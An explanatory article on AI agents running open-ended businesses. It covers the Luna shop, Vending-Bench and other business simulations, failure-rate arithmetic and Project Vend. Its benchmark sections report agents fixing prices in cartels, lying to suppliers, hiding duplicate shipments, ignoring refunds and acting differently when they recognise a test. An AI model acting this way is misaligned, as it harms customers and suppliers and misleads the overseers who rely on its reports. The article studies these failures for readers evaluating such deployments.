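# AI agents that run businesses with no end date: the risks of unattended, open-ended operation

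## What changes when the job has no end

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools such as email, a web browser or a bank card in a loop, choosing each step based on the result of the last. Most agents do a bounded task, such as repairing a program or booking a flight, and stop once a person or a test has checked the result. Since 2025, a few companies have instead given agents jobs with no end point, such as running a shop, a café or a radio station. This is open-ended operation, and much of it is also unattended, meaning that no person watches the agent's actions as they happen.

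Andon Labs and NanoCorp are among those now running such businesses. Andon Labs, a start-up, has put agents in charge of vending machines, radio stations, shops and cafés. It opened its Pion platform to outside operators in September 2026, according to the French article *Andon Labs lance Pion*. NanoCorp offers companies that an agent runs "with no human intervention", according to Y Combinator's *NanoCorp* page.

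### One day in a shop

An AI agent called Luna has run Andon Market, an Andon Labs shop in San Francisco, since April 2026. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that it handles banking, email, bookkeeping, surveillance cameras, purchasing, pricing and the staff rota round the clock. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post from the thirteenth day of trading, Luna wrote that it made dozens of decisions a day. That week it ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards, agreed to sell local artists' work on consignment, and changed employees' schedules, all without prior human approval. It referred a broken checkout tool straight to the "Board", the people it answers to. This is the agent's own account of the usual case, and it leaves out some exceptions. etailment notes that Andon Labs has had to step in several times over labour law.

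Suppose a supplier emails to say the candles will be late. The email reaches the model through the harness, the ordinary software that feeds the model text, runs its tools and restarts it. The harness combines the email with the agent's instructions and any notes it has. The model reads all this as tokens, units of text a few letters long, and usage is billed by the token. It responds with a request, such as to check how many candles are in stock. The harness runs the check and adds the result to the text. The model then rereads the whole text before making its next request, so each step costs more as the exchange gets longer.

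It also fills up the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at one time. Osmani (2026), in the practitioner's guide *Long-running Agents*, notes that models perform worse well before the window is full. The harness can then compact the history into a shorter summary, or end the session (one continuous stretch of work between waking and stopping) and start another. The new session begins blank. Osmani borrows a comparison from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models that Luna runs on, to engineers who work on a project in shifts and arrive with no memory of the shift before. If the agent promised the supplier on Monday to answer by Wednesday, Tuesday's session will have that information only if it is in the notes.

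The agent does not have to do all of this in one loop. Fortune (2026) reported that at Andon Labs, a lead agent acts as a kind of chief executive over sub-agents with narrower jobs such as procurement, customer messages and logistics. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a system built to keep one agent going for weeks, in which each sub-agent has its own tools, message history and context window, and passes only its result back to the main loop. This keeps the lead agent's context window small, but the lead agent never sees the forty web pages behind a sub-agent's recommendation.

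### A task that ends and a duty that doesn't

Osmani advises writing down the done-condition before a long run starts, as explicit, testable criteria in a file outside the model, so that the agent cannot quietly redefine "done" halfway through. He calls this the most valuable single step. A shop with no end date has no done-condition to write down. The owner can see that the shop opened and made sales on a given day, but cannot tell from that whether the agent ordered the same candles twice.

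A very long job can still have an end. Osmani mentions a Claude model that worked on code for more than thirty hours in Anthropic's internal tests, and one such run produced an 11,000-line chat application. That run ended with a program to try out, and a finished program is a natural occasion for a review. Keeping a shop going provides no such occasion, so somebody has to set a review date and keep to it.

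The other loss is the fresh start after each task. Most agents discard what they learned when a task ends, according to *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026). This makes them easy to reason about, because an agent is behaving well if its current instructions are clean and its current actions are authorised. A shop agent carries things forward, including open orders, saved passwords, permissions and promises to staff. Any of these can go wrong long after the session that created it. A stored credential may still open an account that the owner meant to close, or an old summary may outweigh newer evidence because the agent's search of its notes ranks it higher. Filtering new input does not fix such faults because they are already in the records.

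Ding and colleagues define an always-on agent as one whose behaviour at a given moment depends on state it accumulated earlier, beyond the current prompt or task. They require the agent to keep its identity across restarts, own durable records that it can change, and be able to use those records in later action. They also say that where the records have consequences, the system should be able to show what it knew, when it knew it and why it acted.

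The definition covers agents that run continuously, agents that wake on a schedule, and agents that wake in response to an event, such as a customer's message, and carry over state from before. It excludes an agent that runs all the time but wipes its state between requests. According to the paper, the main difficulty for the first two kinds is deciding when it is appropriate to act on stored information at all. For the third, it is deciding whether permission from an earlier session still covers what the agent is about to do. A shop agent usually combines all three patterns, answering messages as they come and checking stock every morning.

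"Always-on" is therefore the broader term. A coding assistant that remembers a project's conventions is always-on by this definition, even though each of its jobs ends. An agent that runs a shop indefinitely is both always-on and open-ended.

### The arithmetic of a year

The chance of success is the natural measure for a bounded task, but it stops being useful when the work has no end.

A failure here is an event that keeps costing money until someone stops it. If failures arrive independently at a constant rate of r per day, the chance of no failure in a very short time dt is 1 − r·dt. Multiplying these chances together over T days gives exp(−rT) for the chance of no failure at all, and the expected number of failures is rT.

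At 1% a day, which sounds respectable, a year gives exp(−3.65), or about 2.6%. The owner should expect 3.65 failures, and about one year in thirteen will bring seven or more. Pushing the chance of a clean year up to 99% would take a rate of roughly one failure per century. Nobody should plan a business around that, so the useful questions are how often the agent fails, how long a failure runs before anyone notices, and what it costs per hour in the meantime. The expected yearly loss is the product:

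failures per year × hours to detection × loss per hour

With a loss of $50 an hour, the yearly figures come out as follows.

| Failure rate | Noticed after 48 hours | Noticed after 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a day (3.65 a year) | $8,760 | $183 |
| 0.1% a day (0.365 a year) | $876 | $18 |

An alarm that goes off within an hour of a failure saves the shop's owner more than an agent that is ten times as reliable, and it is easier to get. The failure rate depends largely on the model, which the owner does not make, but the owner can set up faster detection this week.

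The formula leaves out losses that do not grow with time. If the agent wires $500 to a fraudster, the money is gone whether the owner finds out in a minute or a month. If every failure included a fixed loss of that size, the yearly cost would rise by $1,825. An alarm can't recover that money, so the only way to reduce these losses is to limit what the agent may do.

### How good is the constant rate?

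Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, analysed results that Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had gathered on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering. METR measured the length of each task by how long it takes a human. Ord found that success rates fell with task length roughly as they would if the agent had a fixed chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Under this model, each agent has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

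Ord explains the exponential curve by treating a long task as a chain of subtasks, all of which the agent must complete. If each subtask has an independent chance of failure proportional to its length, success falls exponentially with task length, however the task is divided. Under this model, the task length for 80% success should be about 0.32 times the length for 50% success. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, METR had measured 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

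Ord measures half-life in human working time, so a busy shop agent reaches its half-life sooner than an idle one. An agent that does eight human hours of work a day and fails at a rate of 1% a day has a half-life of about 550 human hours, compared with 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models last far longer, and reordering candles is easier than research engineering, but the gap is a reason not to assume 1% just because it is a round number. In METR's tests, a failure also ends the attempt, whereas a shop stays open after a failure and may have several ongoing failures at once.

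In February 2026, Ord withdrew his hypothesis of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, persuaded by Hamilton (2026). Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool of survival analysis whose shape parameter is 1 if the failure rate is constant and less than 1 if it falls as the task goes on. Every model came out below 1, with the best ones between 0.6 and 0.9 and humans at about 0.37, and Hamilton took this to mean that agents get past problems as they work. Ord also called the task lengths at which agents are 99% reliable "deeply uncertain", because two curves that fit the data about equally well give lengths that differ twentyfold.

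The withdrawal may have been premature. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of this kind cannot show whether the rate falls within a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant rate, can produce the same curve. If half of a hundred shops fail at 0.2% a day and the other half at 1.8%, the average is still 1%, but about 24 get through the year without a failure, instead of the two or three expected if every shop failed at 1%. Nearly all of those 24 belong to the half with the lower rate. Anyone who timed only first failures would see the rate fall from 1% to about 0.2%, though no shop had improved.

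Repeated runs of the same task can help to tell the two apart. Zhao found no evidence of a falling rate in such runs. In the older of METR's two data releases, they suggested a rising rate for the five strongest models, but in the newer release the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. All of these findings rest on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data, so it is unclear whether the rate rises or falls. A constant rate remains a sensible planning assumption, mainly because it needs only one number and nobody has shown in which direction it is wrong.

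Independence is the weaker half of the assumption. If repeated runs of a task were independent, about 60% of the sets would come out all successes or all failures. The actual share is 83%, according to an analysis by Drew Nguyen and William Fithian that Zhao cites. Agents tend to keep failing at the same things. In a shop, where the same duties recur every week, this suggests that an agent that gets the payroll wrong once will keep getting it wrong until someone fixes the cause. The average loss may be the same as if failures were independent, but fewer owners bear it and each of them loses more.

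Automatic recovery has the opposite effect. During a 23-day deployment of Brady's system, 714 calls to the model timed out, about 38 for every day of operation, and several sub-agents crashed. The software restarted what it had to without anyone intervening. This evidence comes from one system, whose only user also built it. The failures were also easy for software to catch, because a call that returns nothing has plainly failed. A wrong price is harder to catch because it raises no error. The failures left for the owner are therefore disproportionately those that raise no error, which take longest to find.

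The model can also change while the business is operating. Luna was running on Claude Fable 5 in July, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), and *Andon Labs lance Pion* reports that the shop and café improved as new models came out. Three months without incident are evidence about an agent, but that evidence is out of date once the operator swaps the model.

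### Spending, drift, timers and supervisors

The terms of the formula point to areas where an open-ended business gets into trouble. One is spending. The agent buys stock, and it also costs money to run, even when the shop sells nothing. Osmani warns that unless software outside the agent enforces a hard cap, an agent can spend a week's model budget in an afternoon.

An agent drifts gradually from what its owner asked for as the harness summarises the original goal and later summarises the summary. No single event marks the start of the drift, so nothing triggers an alarm, and it can go undetected for months.

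Timers matter because an agent that has stopped does not start itself. If the timer breaks, no error message appears, because nothing is running that could produce one. From outside, the failure looks the same as a period when the agent has no work to do.

That leaves the supervisor, the person or other agent that sets direction, approves actions or reviews what the agent did. How often and how carefully the supervisor checks largely determines how long a quiet failure goes unnoticed. A supervisor who checks every four days and catches every problem finds a failure two days after it starts, on average. With a 1% chance of failure each day and a loss of $50 an hour until it is found, this is the case with an expected loss of $8,760 a year.

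## Testing the agent in a simulated business

An owner can use a simulated business to see how an agent fails before it handles real money. A program tracks the date, stock and bank balance, calculates what customers buy, and sends the bills. The agent gets roughly the tools it would have in a real shop. At the end of the simulated period, the program reports how much money is left.

### A year with a vending machine

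The best-known simulation is Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a vending machine. Andon Labs published it in 2025 and has since replaced it with a harder version. According to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for a spot in San Francisco. It searches the internet for wholesalers and orders by email. New email arrives only overnight, so the agent has to wait until the next day for a supplier's reply. The goods go to a storage unit, and the agent has to move them into the machine. Card payments reach the bank account within a day, but cash stays in the machine until the agent collects it.

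The run ends early if the agent fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row. Otherwise, the business runs for 365 days, and the score is the final bank balance, which doesn't include the value of unsold stock.

The simulation uses a formula to calculate how much customers buy. Each product has a base level of sales, a reference price and a price elasticity, which sets how fast sales fall as the price rises. The program then adjusts for the weekday, the season and the weather. Suppose a soda sells ten cans a day at its reference price of $2, with an elasticity of 1.5, and the agent buys it at $1 a can. Raising the price by 10%, to $2.20, cuts sales by 15%, to 8.5 cans, and daily profit barely changes, from $10 to $10.20. Paying a wholesaler $1.40 a can has a much larger effect, cutting daily profit at the $2 price from $10 to $6.

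A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and a model writes 60 to 100 million tokens, far more than any context window holds.

### How the first agents collapsed

The agents in the 2025 paper were erratic. The Decoder reported that the best models had some impressive runs, but every model also had runs that broke down, usually after a small factual error. For example, an agent would misread a delivery date and assume an order had arrived when it hadn't. It would then get stuck in a loop or abandon the business, and it rarely recovered. In one run, Claude tried to report the $2 daily fee to the FBI. That story also came up in *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast episode with Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund of Andon Labs.

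This kind of escalation can start with a false line in the agent's history, such as "the order has arrived", which influences everything the agent does next. But the machine is empty, sales have stopped and the fee is still being deducted from the account. An accusation of fraud is one way to reconcile the false line with these facts.

The breakdowns occurred regardless of the context window's size, so a full window does not seem to explain them, and a larger one is unlikely to prevent them. Poor notes also cause failures, but an agent can misread a delivery date even when the date is still in its context.

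The collapse is easy to see from outside because sales go to zero while the agent keeps sending messages. An alarm that goes off after two days without a sale would catch it, and developers can test the alarm inexpensively in a simulation.

### Scores since then

Andon Labs drew on its experience with real vending machines for the second version. Suppliers may now quote absurd prices or switch the goods after agreeing a deal. Deliveries can arrive late, trusted wholesalers can go out of business, and customers can demand refunds. The agents also got better tools for notes and reminders.

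Scores have still risen quickly. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 led the field in early 2026 with an average of just over $8,000. By September GPT-6 Astra had reached $15,514.70. In mid-November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was ahead of it with $16,484.21, according to a Chinese press report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000 a year, a figure repeated in *Vending-Bench 2* by the research organisation Epoch AI. The best model makes about a quarter of that, though the $63,000 was calculated, not earned by a person playing the game.

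Andon Labs found that the leading models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and get low prices by haggling or finding another supplier. GPT-5.1 was worse at buying. It paid $2.40 for a can of soda and $6 for an energy drink, and in one case it paid a supplier that turned out to have gone out of business.

Small differences in rank mean little. In September, Claude Opus 5's average was $245 higher than Opus 4.7's, but the two averages had margins of error of $2,094 and $1,181. An average also doesn't show the worst year, which is what an owner most needs to know about. Andon Labs runs each model only five or six times. If an agent gets through five simulated years without a collapse, its true chance of collapsing could still be as high as 45% a year. At that rate, it would have about a 5% chance of surviving all five years (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05), so luck is hard to rule out.

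Bringing that upper limit down to 5% takes 59 clean runs. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports model fees of $810 per run for GPT-6 Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol, whose score was 93% of Astra's. The 59 runs would cost nearly $48,000 with Astra and about $6,100 with Sol. An owner with a small budget may be better off with the cheaper model because they can afford to test it properly.

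### Agents that fix prices

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but each is scored on its own balance.

Suppose two agents run machines side by side, each pays $1 for a bottle of water, and customers there buy 100 bottles a week. If both charge $3, each sells 50 and makes $100. If one cuts its price to $2.90, it sells all 100 and makes $190. The other then cuts its price too, and the price falls towards $1, where neither makes a profit. An agreement to stay at $3 is good for both agents and bad for customers, but an agent that breaks it makes more money until the other responds. In the United States, competitors who make such an agreement risk prosecution under the Sherman Act.

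Several of Anthropic's models have made such agreements. Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also steered competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied it. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that this successor still joined cartels, but did so less often and made less money. Less than two weeks later, the company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) called the new Claude Fable 5 a partial step back. In five Arena games, Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted its invitations, but GPT-5.5 never did. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8.

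Fable 5's reasoning is more worrying than the count. In one run it rejected price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in that run it considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". An owner who checked whether the model knew the law would have been wrongly reassured.

The agents' conduct changed with each release, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reported that it also broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Opus 5.5 later considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

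Opus 5.5 still deceived its suppliers. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time, or if the reasoning shows that the model made the number up on purpose. In one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its last distributor had charged the lower prices. In another, it claimed a discount that its supplier had refused, and a new supplier matched it. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes for every later session to follow.

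Agents can win without being dishonest. GPT-6 Astra never lied and led the September table. Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. But GPT-6 Sol, the first GPT model that Andon Labs has seen lie to suppliers, scored nearly as well as Astra and won three of its four Arena games. Because honest and dishonest agents can end up with similar balances, someone has to read their emails to tell them apart.

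One defence of the models is that bluffing is part of some games, such as Diplomacy, and that the instructions tell the agent it will be judged "solely on your bank account balance". This defence has some merit for a haggling tactic, but less when the model's own reasoning has just labelled the plan illegal. It is also weaker because a real owner's instructions may well be as blunt as the simulation's.

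### Start-ups where mistakes show up late

In a vending machine business, a bad price cuts sales the next day. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) simulates a start-up in which bad decisions take longer to show their effects. The agent has $200,000 and one year. It chooses contracts, assigns a fixed staff to them and pays wages that rise with every completed job. A missed deadline costs 35% of the advertised reward. About a third of the jobs come from bad clients. Once the agent accepts one of these jobs, the program increases the work until the deadline is nearly impossible to meet. Bad clients pay well, so the agent can't identify them by the reward they offer. It can identify them only by repeated failures on jobs for the same client, and it has to write their names down because the harness keeps only the last 20 turns.

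An agent that picks jobs at random, finishes all the honest ones and fails the rest earns about 57% of the advertised rewards before wages (0.68 − 0.32 × 0.35). Half the models did worse than random, taking a higher proportion of bad jobs than the 32% on the market.

He et al. ran each of 12 models three times, changing the random seed, which determines the simulation's chance events, for each run. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $1.27 million on average and GLM-5 with $1.21 million, at an eleventh of the inference cost. GPT-5.4 also passed $1 million. Seven of the 12 ended below the $200,000 they started with. Bad clients accounted for 47% of the bankruptcies, and in two-thirds of the runs the agent's notes contained no blacklist. How much an agent used its notes was the best predictor of success.

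The successful models settled on one or two clients early. Each finished job builds trust with that client, which cuts the work needed for the next job by up to half. Models that worked for many clients never got this reduction, while their wage bill kept growing. The gap between the two groups appeared after about 60 days, so a 30-day test would have missed it.

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) uses a larger business with less direct feedback. The agent runs a subscription-software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, advertising, research and support through 34 tools, and can take any number of steps in each simulated week. There are 26 groups of customers with different tastes. The agent can't see how satisfied they are or what they would pay, so it has to infer both from cancellations, support requests and simulated social media.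 Advertising costs money immediately, but subscriptions take months to recover it, and a fall in quality leads to lost customers weeks later.

Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished above $1 million in their best runs, and even they did not make money in every run. No model matched a baseline that used fixed rules and no AI.

*CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models and put eight companies in the same market. Each company starts with $500,000 in cash and sets its policy once a week for 500 days. The score is final cash plus the liquidation value of the inventory, minus the company's starting value, so zero means the company broke even. The comparison player, Rule CEO, follows a fixed policy for prices, inventory and spending. Each player's average covers 24 companies.

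| Player | Average result | Went bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +$116,940 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +$98,440 | 0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +$8,040 | 0% |
| Rule CEO | −$47,300 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −$114,500 | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$119,790 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −$159,330 | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −$314,360 | 12.5% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −$434,880 | 37.5% |

Three of the eight models beat the rule. Only 16 of the 216 companies went bankrupt, but 145 ended with a loss, so an owner who watched only for bankruptcy would have missed most of the failures.

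The ranking depends partly on each company's position in the market, so Yan and colleagues also replayed the same market with the rule in place of one agent. In that comparison, DeepSeek V4 Flash finished about $14,000 ahead of the rule despite its lower average. The replays also show how an agent affects its competitors. Replacing the rule with Astra improved the company's result by $116,000 and its seven rivals' combined result by $350,000. Replacing it with Sol gained the company $132,000 and cost the rivals $221,000.

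To check that these effects did not depend on the particular rule, the researchers repeated one set of runs with a player that never changes its opening settings. Seven of the eight agents still moved the market's total in the same direction. The researchers did not rank the agents against this player. That ranking would have been useful, because an owner should expect an agent to at least beat a player that does nothing.

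### Why a fixed rule can beat a frontier model

Delay and noise account for much of the difficulty. In CEO Arena, a research project typically takes 45 to 150 days to pay off, and the agent makes a new decision every seven days, so it has between 6 and 21 chances to change course before it learns whether the project was a good idea. Weekly changes in sales are also mostly due to chance, which makes them a poor guide for the agent's decisions.

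Suppose weekly demand is a constant plus random noise with variance σ². A rule that always orders the average is wrong only by that week's noise, so its squared error averages σ². An agent that orders whatever sold last week is wrong by the difference between two weeks' noise, so its squared error averages 2σ², even though it responds to new data every week. If demand then shifts permanently by an amount d, the fixed rule's average squared error becomes σ² + d², while the agent's is still 2σ² once a week has passed. Ordering last week's sales is therefore better only if the shift is larger than the noise's standard deviation. A capable agent would do better than either by averaging over several weeks, but it would have to avoid reacting fully to each week's sales.

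An agent can also fail by taking on too much work at once. For example, suppose two jobs each need the whole staff for ten days, and each is due 12 days after the agent accepts it. An agent that accepts both immediately and splits the staff between them finishes both on day 20 and misses both deadlines. An agent that follows a simple rule of one job at a time finishes the first on day 10, then accepts the second and finishes it on day 20, so both are on time. He et al. found that frontier models over-committed in this way and also assigned jobs to staff with the wrong skills.

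Agents can also stop adapting. In CEO-Bench, Opus 4.8 explored widely at first, then built up a cash reserve and became passive. It had won more customers than Fable 5 but lost all of them partway through the run. Fable 5 kept adjusting until late in its run. A rule for reordering stock is less sophisticated than an agent, but it works the same way on day 400 as on day 4.

The comparison favors Rule CEO in one respect, because Yan and colleagues chose it by trying out policies in 75 simulated worlds. The rule therefore reflects a good deal of knowledge about that market, while each agent starts with none. A new shop would have no such rule. Rule CEO also lost money, so beating it is a modest achievement.

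Stronger models have since joined the two best in CEO Arena, and the CEO-Bench result may not hold for them. The winners' habits are more durable evidence. Astra kept trimming stock and unused capacity, and Qwen used explicit rules for when to reverse a price or a budget. For routine work such as reordering candles, an owner can have the agent write down a similar rule, let ordinary software carry it out, and keep the model for cases the rule doesn't cover. Running the rule alone in the simulation also gives the owner a fair baseline for judging the agent.

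### What a good score licenses

A bad score is more informative than a good one. An agent that orders twice or pays a bankrupt supplier in a simulation will very likely do the same in a real shop, where the emails are messier. A good score justifies a small trial with money the owner can afford to lose, but not leaving the agent unattended, because simulations leave out much of what makes that hard.

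Simulated businesses leave out the waiting that a real business involves. In YC-Bench the agent itself moves the clock forward to the next event, and in CEO Arena the market does not move until every company's decision window has closed. Neither simulation can therefore test what happens when an agent wakes too late or its timer breaks. Simulating a longer period does not help much. EnterpriseArena, another business simulation, covers eleven years, but in 132 monthly steps.

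The simulated year also has an end, and the agent knows when it is. In Vending-Bench 2 a sensible agent stops buying stock towards the end, because leftover stock is worth nothing. It also has little reason to look after customers it won't serve again, and more reason to break a truce, since nobody can retaliate after the last day. A shop with no end date needs an agent that keeps restocking, looks after its customers and sticks to its truces. Owners who build their own simulation should hide the final day from the agent or, as Yan and colleagues did, give the remaining stock a value.

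Simulations simplify the people a business deals with. The suppliers in Vending-Bench are language models, and Chen and colleagues object that such a supplier can reward promises no real business would believe. They therefore made most outcomes in CEO-Bench follow explicit rules. For example, a customer subscribes when the quality exceeds a set minimum for the price. These rules stop an agent from winning deals with empty promises, but they also leave out reporters, angry neighbours and employees who know labour law. In one Arena game, Opus 5 reasoned, correctly for the simulation, that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens because there was no clear penalty.

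The agent may also recognise the test. In November Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th on Vending-Bench 2, with $9,628.48. It had identified the simulation and recalled the paper, including the elasticity, reference price and base sales of each product. 新智元 reports that it took a supplier's bankruptcy for a set-up and a customer's complaint for an exam question. It placed only small orders, so it never got wholesale prices and paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods. Andon Labs attributed only part of the poor result to this caution. For their own simulation, He and colleagues had presented novelty as a protection against such recall, but that protection ends once their paper appears in a model's training data.

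Recognising a simulation can also make an agent bolder. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment to a customer "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". An owner therefore cannot correct for the effect by assuming that the agent will behave slightly better or worse in the real shop. Developers' own tests do not settle how it will behave there either. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic's reviewers found signs in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, up from 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic gave little indication of how the behaviour changed as a result.

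An owner can reduce some of these problems by building the simulation from the shop's own products, suppliers and past emails. Such a simulation is harder to recognise than a published one, and the agent's failures in it are closer to the ones that will matter in the real shop. Real suppliers and customers are harder to imitate, which is why Anthropic called a shop in the physical world the logical next step after Vending-Bench.

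## Running a small trial with real money

A trial with real money involves real suppliers, customers and employees, which a simulation can only imitate. Since 2025, Anthropic, Andon Labs and Bottleneck Labs have run several of these trials, from a refrigerator in an office to a shop with a three-year lease. Most lost money, but the amounts are hard to compare because the published results often leave out the cost of running the model or the time people spent helping the agent.

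### Help that does not appear in the accounts

For about a month in the spring of 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) explains that the agent, nicknamed Claudius, started with some money and instructions to make a profit. It chose the products, set the prices and took requests from Anthropic's staff on Slack, a workplace messaging service.

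The trial was only partly real. The agent, Claudius, had an email tool that could not send real email, and Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler without telling it. Andon Labs' employees also restocked the refrigerator for an hourly fee. But the customers were real people, and they soon found the agent's weaknesses. After one customer asked for a tungsten cube, others did too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most sharply when Claudius bought a large batch of cubes and priced them below what it had paid.

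Claudius also gave Anthropic employees 25% off, although they were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it said it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that costs $15 online, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business.

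The second phase went better, according to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025). The agent ran on newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5) and had a customer database, a web browser and a stock list that showed what each item had cost. Anthropic also made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request. The business grew to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

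Anthropic made many changes at once, so it is hard to tell which ones led to the improvement. The customers' behavior also changed, as staff grew tired of pressing the agent for discounts. Anthropic suspected that one addition, an AI chief executive, had not helped. That agent once reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and gave the gap as $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80. An owner should use the bank statement rather than the agent's reports to judge a trial's results.

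The agents also still needed what Anthropic called "a great deal of human support". People delivered the goods and stacked the shelves. They also had to approve purchases, because Anthropic had deliberately kept the agent away from payment pages. Employees prevented some serious mistakes too. One stopped the agents from signing a contract to fix the price of onions in advance, which a 1958 US law forbids. Another stepped in when Claudius offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Anthropic did not estimate what this support cost.

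Andon Labs had described the same problem in its other machines a few months earlier. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) states that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit "despite regular intervention" by its team. In one case, an agent agreed to sell a customer credit at the happy-hour price, to spend whenever he liked. If happy hour means half price, a customer who pays $10 now gets $20 of goods later, so the shop has in effect borrowed $10 and must repay $20 in goods.

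A trial with this much help cannot show how the agent would do unattended. An owner can learn some of this by logging every intervention, the minutes it took and the loss it probably prevented. If a person spends three hours a month on a machine and stops one $400 mistake, a reported profit of $300 would have been a $100 loss without that help.

### Separating set-up costs from running losses

Andon Market, the San Francisco shop run by the agent Luna, is a much larger trial. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in an account, and told Luna to open a shop and make a profit. Luna found painters and contractors, interviewed about twenty applicants and hired two full-time employees. The shop sells candles, books, games and food.

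bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, gives an early loss of about $13,000 for an AI-run shop in San Francisco. That figure means little without a breakdown of the costs. A loss made up mostly of one-time costs, such as paint, shelves and opening stock, will shrink, but rent and wages recur every month.

Luna estimated the shop's operating costs at about $14,300 a month and its revenue at $6,000 to $8,000, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). By those estimates, the shop loses roughly $7,300 a month, not counting set-up costs.

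The estimate is probably too low. Rent takes up all but $6,800 of the $14,300. Two full-time employees together work about 347 hours a month, so spending all of the $6,800 on wages would pay them less than $20 an hour and leave nothing for stock or electricity.

Luna also calculated that the shop would break even at about $500 a day in sales, bzh.life reports. That is close to the $14,300 in monthly costs divided by 30 days, which is right only if the $14,300 includes the cost of the goods. If it does not, and goods cost half their selling price, only half of sales would be left to cover the other costs, so the shop would need to sell $28,600 a month, or about $950 a day.

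Actual sales have been much lower. etailment reports revenue of about $20,000 in the first five months, or around $130 a day. Over the same period, Andon Labs owed Anthropic about as much for running the model that manages the shop.

Reports differ on how much money is left. Luna was "down $62,000" after four months, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which summarises a New York Times article. A month later, etailment put the remaining budget at just over $60,000, a loss of a little under $40,000. The first figure may include the bill for the model, since a $40,000 loss plus $20,000 for the model comes close to $62,000. Or somebody may have written "down" for "down to". Neither explanation is confirmed.

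The difference matters for judging the trial. A loss of $62,000 in four months averages $15,500 a month, more than the early loss of $13,000, so the shop would not be improving. A loss of $40,000 in five months averages $8,000 a month, which would suggest that losses were shrinking. Both readings are possible because the reports do not give the shop's monthly income and costs.

Some of the losses come from Luna's decisions. The shop charges $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25. Entrepreneur reports that Luna approved every request for time off, including some short-notice requests that left nobody to open the shop. Each day the shop is closed costs about $250 in rent, plus lost sales. Luna also posted an employee's pay in a public Slack channel. That mistake doesn't appear in the shop's accounts, but it may matter more to the employee than the losses that do.

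People do a good deal to keep the store running, although Luna wrote in April that if the store failed, the failure would be its own, "not a team of engineers pulling levers behind a curtain". Andon Labs formally employs the staff, guarantees their pay and handles personnel matters. According to News Anyway, a monitoring system compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the lab, whose employees can then step in. Kaia Rivera, who opens the shop each morning, told The New York Times that she has to "boss the boss" because Luna forgets things.

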